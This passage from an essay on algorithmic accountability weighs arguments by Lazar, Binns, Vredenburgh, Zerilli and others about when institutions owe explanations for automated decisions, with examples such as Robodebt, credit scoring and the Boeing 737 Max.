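Some systems stop working when people learn how they work. Lazar accepts that this can sometimes override the duty to explain, but thinks it counts mainly against explaining a system to the people subject to its decisions, since they could game it. The community can receive its explanation through representatives. For example, an army that uses AI against an enemy needn't explain its decisions to the enemy, but it owes an explanation, in a secure setting, to the representatives of the people it protects.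 In *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, de Laat (2018) similarly concluded that, for machine learning more generally, full transparency was feasible only for oversight bodies and extending it to the public was normally inadvisable.

The military comparison understates the harm of secrecy, because benefits claimants, unlike enemy soldiers, belong to the community and are owed an explanation. If an agency hides its fraud checks from claimants, they can establish only that somebody they helped elect has looked at the checks. This doesn't meet the publicity requirement unless the representatives publish what they examined and found. They could report, for instance, that the checks ignore nationality and that a minister approved them, without revealing which transactions trigger an investigation.

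### Reasons that everyone could accept

Reuben Binns, who led the 2018 experiment on styles of explanation, asks what should happen when people reject the explanation they get. A bank might defend its credit scores by citing the past success of its method, the scientific rigour of a psychometric test or even divine providence, and a customer could reject any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always settle the dispute, but always using the customer's standards would let one sceptic block an accurate and fair system.

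Binns borrows a solution from political philosophy, the idea of public reason, which John Rawls did much to develop. It requires people who impose rules on others to justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Equality of opportunity would qualify, and on some accounts so would widely accepted science, but a religious doctrine wouldn't. The requirement also limits complaints, so a man whom landlords used to favour because of his religion can't object when a scoring program ends that advantage.

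Binns's argument mainly supports disclosing reasons. A lender couldn't defend a refusal merely by saying that a neural network had produced it. It would have to defend its goals, data, error rates and threshold, which would require disclosing part of the process but not all of it.

Public reason is better at excluding bad grounds than at choosing among acceptable ones. In the loan example, the lender could defend deducting 20, 30 or 40 points for a missed payment by saying that people who miss payments default more often. Only the loan records could show which deduction fits best. The acceptable reason given for a decision might also not be the one that produced it. Lazar thinks it is probably more important that the reasons are on the public record, so that people can object to them, than that everyone could accept them.

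### Explanations people can use

In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh focuses on the individual. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of. She argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. They need this most in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid.

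To comment on a rule or challenge a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as which habits help people repay loans. Vredenburgh thinks this causal information also discourages harmful gaming, because it encourages people to become better borrowers rather than just look like them.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence without an explanation often isn't enough. Employers rejected Kyle Behm for a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants wouldn't have known to do so. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates. She cites an Indiana scheme to automate decisions about welfare eligibility. People received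 notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

Vredenburgh thinks a high-level description of the rule is usually enough, without the source code or the decision-maker's motives. The Robodebt case supports her view. The program spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so a seasonal worker who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the program had handled their files.

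Vredenburgh's argument supports disclosing reasons with a short account of the rule, and asking for more justification when statistics suggest unfairness. The main risk is that an institution describes a rule that its program doesn't follow. She acknowledges that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to comply.

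Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, by contrast, argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT, a research group they are affiliated with. This criticism seems to weaken the case for an individual right more than the case for Lazar's duty, which a government can often fulfil by explaining a system once. Vredenburgh already restricts the right she defends to important decisions, and she accepts that explanations are sometimes the wrong remedy. If one credit score controls access to every loan, requiring banks to use several different scoring models may help people more than a better explanation would.

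### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

These arguments apply to human officials as well as programs. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators nevertheless demand more of machines. Loan officers may be swayed by an applicant's clothes, and judges may find a legal justification after settling on an outcome, yet nobody asks them to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. We explain people's actions by giving their reasons, for example that Mary stayed home on Saturday because she had overspent and was saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think machine decisions should be explained at the same level, for example by listing which factors counted and how much. If regulators insisted on inspecting a program's "innards", they might exclude the most capable systems from the fields that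 would gain most from them.

The demand for explanation may have a psychological cause. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs Zerilli and colleagues' argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the step from equal opacity to equal standards. That step does look weak, because one of two equally opaque decision-makers may be easier to make more transparent.

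In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a stricter standard of transparency for machines than for people in some cases. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. An automatic system "believed" that the plane's nose was too high and pushed it down. That explanation is true, but it leaves out the design fault that allowed one broken sensor to mislead the system. Engineers can redesign a program far more easily than anyone can change how a person's mind works, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for faults in a program than for faults in human thinking.

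They add that some networks rely on combinations of inputs that match no human concept. An image classifier might recognise dogs using a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into an ordinary belief about dogs, and a simplified translation might be unfaithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such systems need explanations in terms of their design. But an applicant who received a formula like this would be no better informed. The example is a better argument for avoiding such networks in important decisions than for publishing their details.

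### An official and a program with the same reason

Suppose a loan officer and a neural network each refuse the same applicant, and both letters say that she missed a payment in March. She needs that information from both so that she can dispute the entry if it is wrong. The network's weights would help her no more than a scan of the officer's brain. For such letters, Zerilli and colleagues are right to hold algorithms to the human standard of explanation. A legal argument on Verfassungsblog supports the same standard because the agency remains fully responsible for its decision and people can question the agency about it in ordinary language.

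The lender may have more work to do to justify the network's decision than the officer's, even though the stated reason is the same. If the officer followed a lending policy, the managers who adopted it can defend it. But the network may have derived its penalty for a missed payment from past loans, without anyone deciding that the penalty was reasonable. By Lazar's standard, the lender can't show that an authorised person adopted that rule until somebody examines and approves it.

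An examiner can also investigate the network more thoroughly than they could a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that people have a right to privacy that protects them from some intrusive forms of transparency, while machines don't. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues for rights to test algorithms, on the grounds that they repeat the same decisions across thousands of cases and that nobody can cross-examine them. These tests don't require disclosing the model's internals, and licensed representatives could carry them out in high-risk fields.

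Zerilli and colleagues respond to the point about scale by noting that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions of people. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Even on that view, a network that decides 100,000 applications would need more scrutiny than an officer who decides 500. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in principle. An applicant can expect the same kind of letter whether the officer or the network decides, but the lender should test the network more thoroughly.

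### Acceptance that a decision doesn't deserve

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht favour giving reasons because doing so can make people more willing to accept decisions. But a well-worded justification can also win acceptance for a decision that doesn't deserve it. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added "because I have to make copies". Like the empty reasons in the German experiment, her reason gave them no useful information.

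The problem gets worse if an agency makes acceptance its goal. Suppose it learns that its program wrongly refuses benefits to seasonal workers. It could spend a year repairing the program or a week improving its letters, and a survey might show the same rise in acceptance either way. An agency that cared only about the survey would rewrite the letters, and the workers would feel better about the refusals but still have no benefits.

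The best reply is that people can contest a public reason. If the agency announces that it averages income over the year, a seasonal worker can show that this misrepresents her earnings, and a lawyer can ask which law permits the averaging. Even an insincere reason commits the agency to a rule, and critics can check whether it applies that rule to other people. They have much less to challenge if the agency gives no reason.

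This protection depends on how the agency gives its reasons. A reason given only in private letters isn't public in the relevant sense, because nobody can compare the letters. Critics also need to see enough of the process to check whether the program follows the stated rule, and someone must have the power to overturn its decisions.

Lazar's publicity requirement concerns what people could find out rather than what they believe, so an agency's popularity doesn't show whether it meets the requirement. An agency that wants to deserve acceptance could ask whether people would still accept its decisions after learning how it made them. If seasonal workers stopped accepting their refusals once they heard about the averaging, the survey had measured the quality of the letters rather than the fairness of the program.
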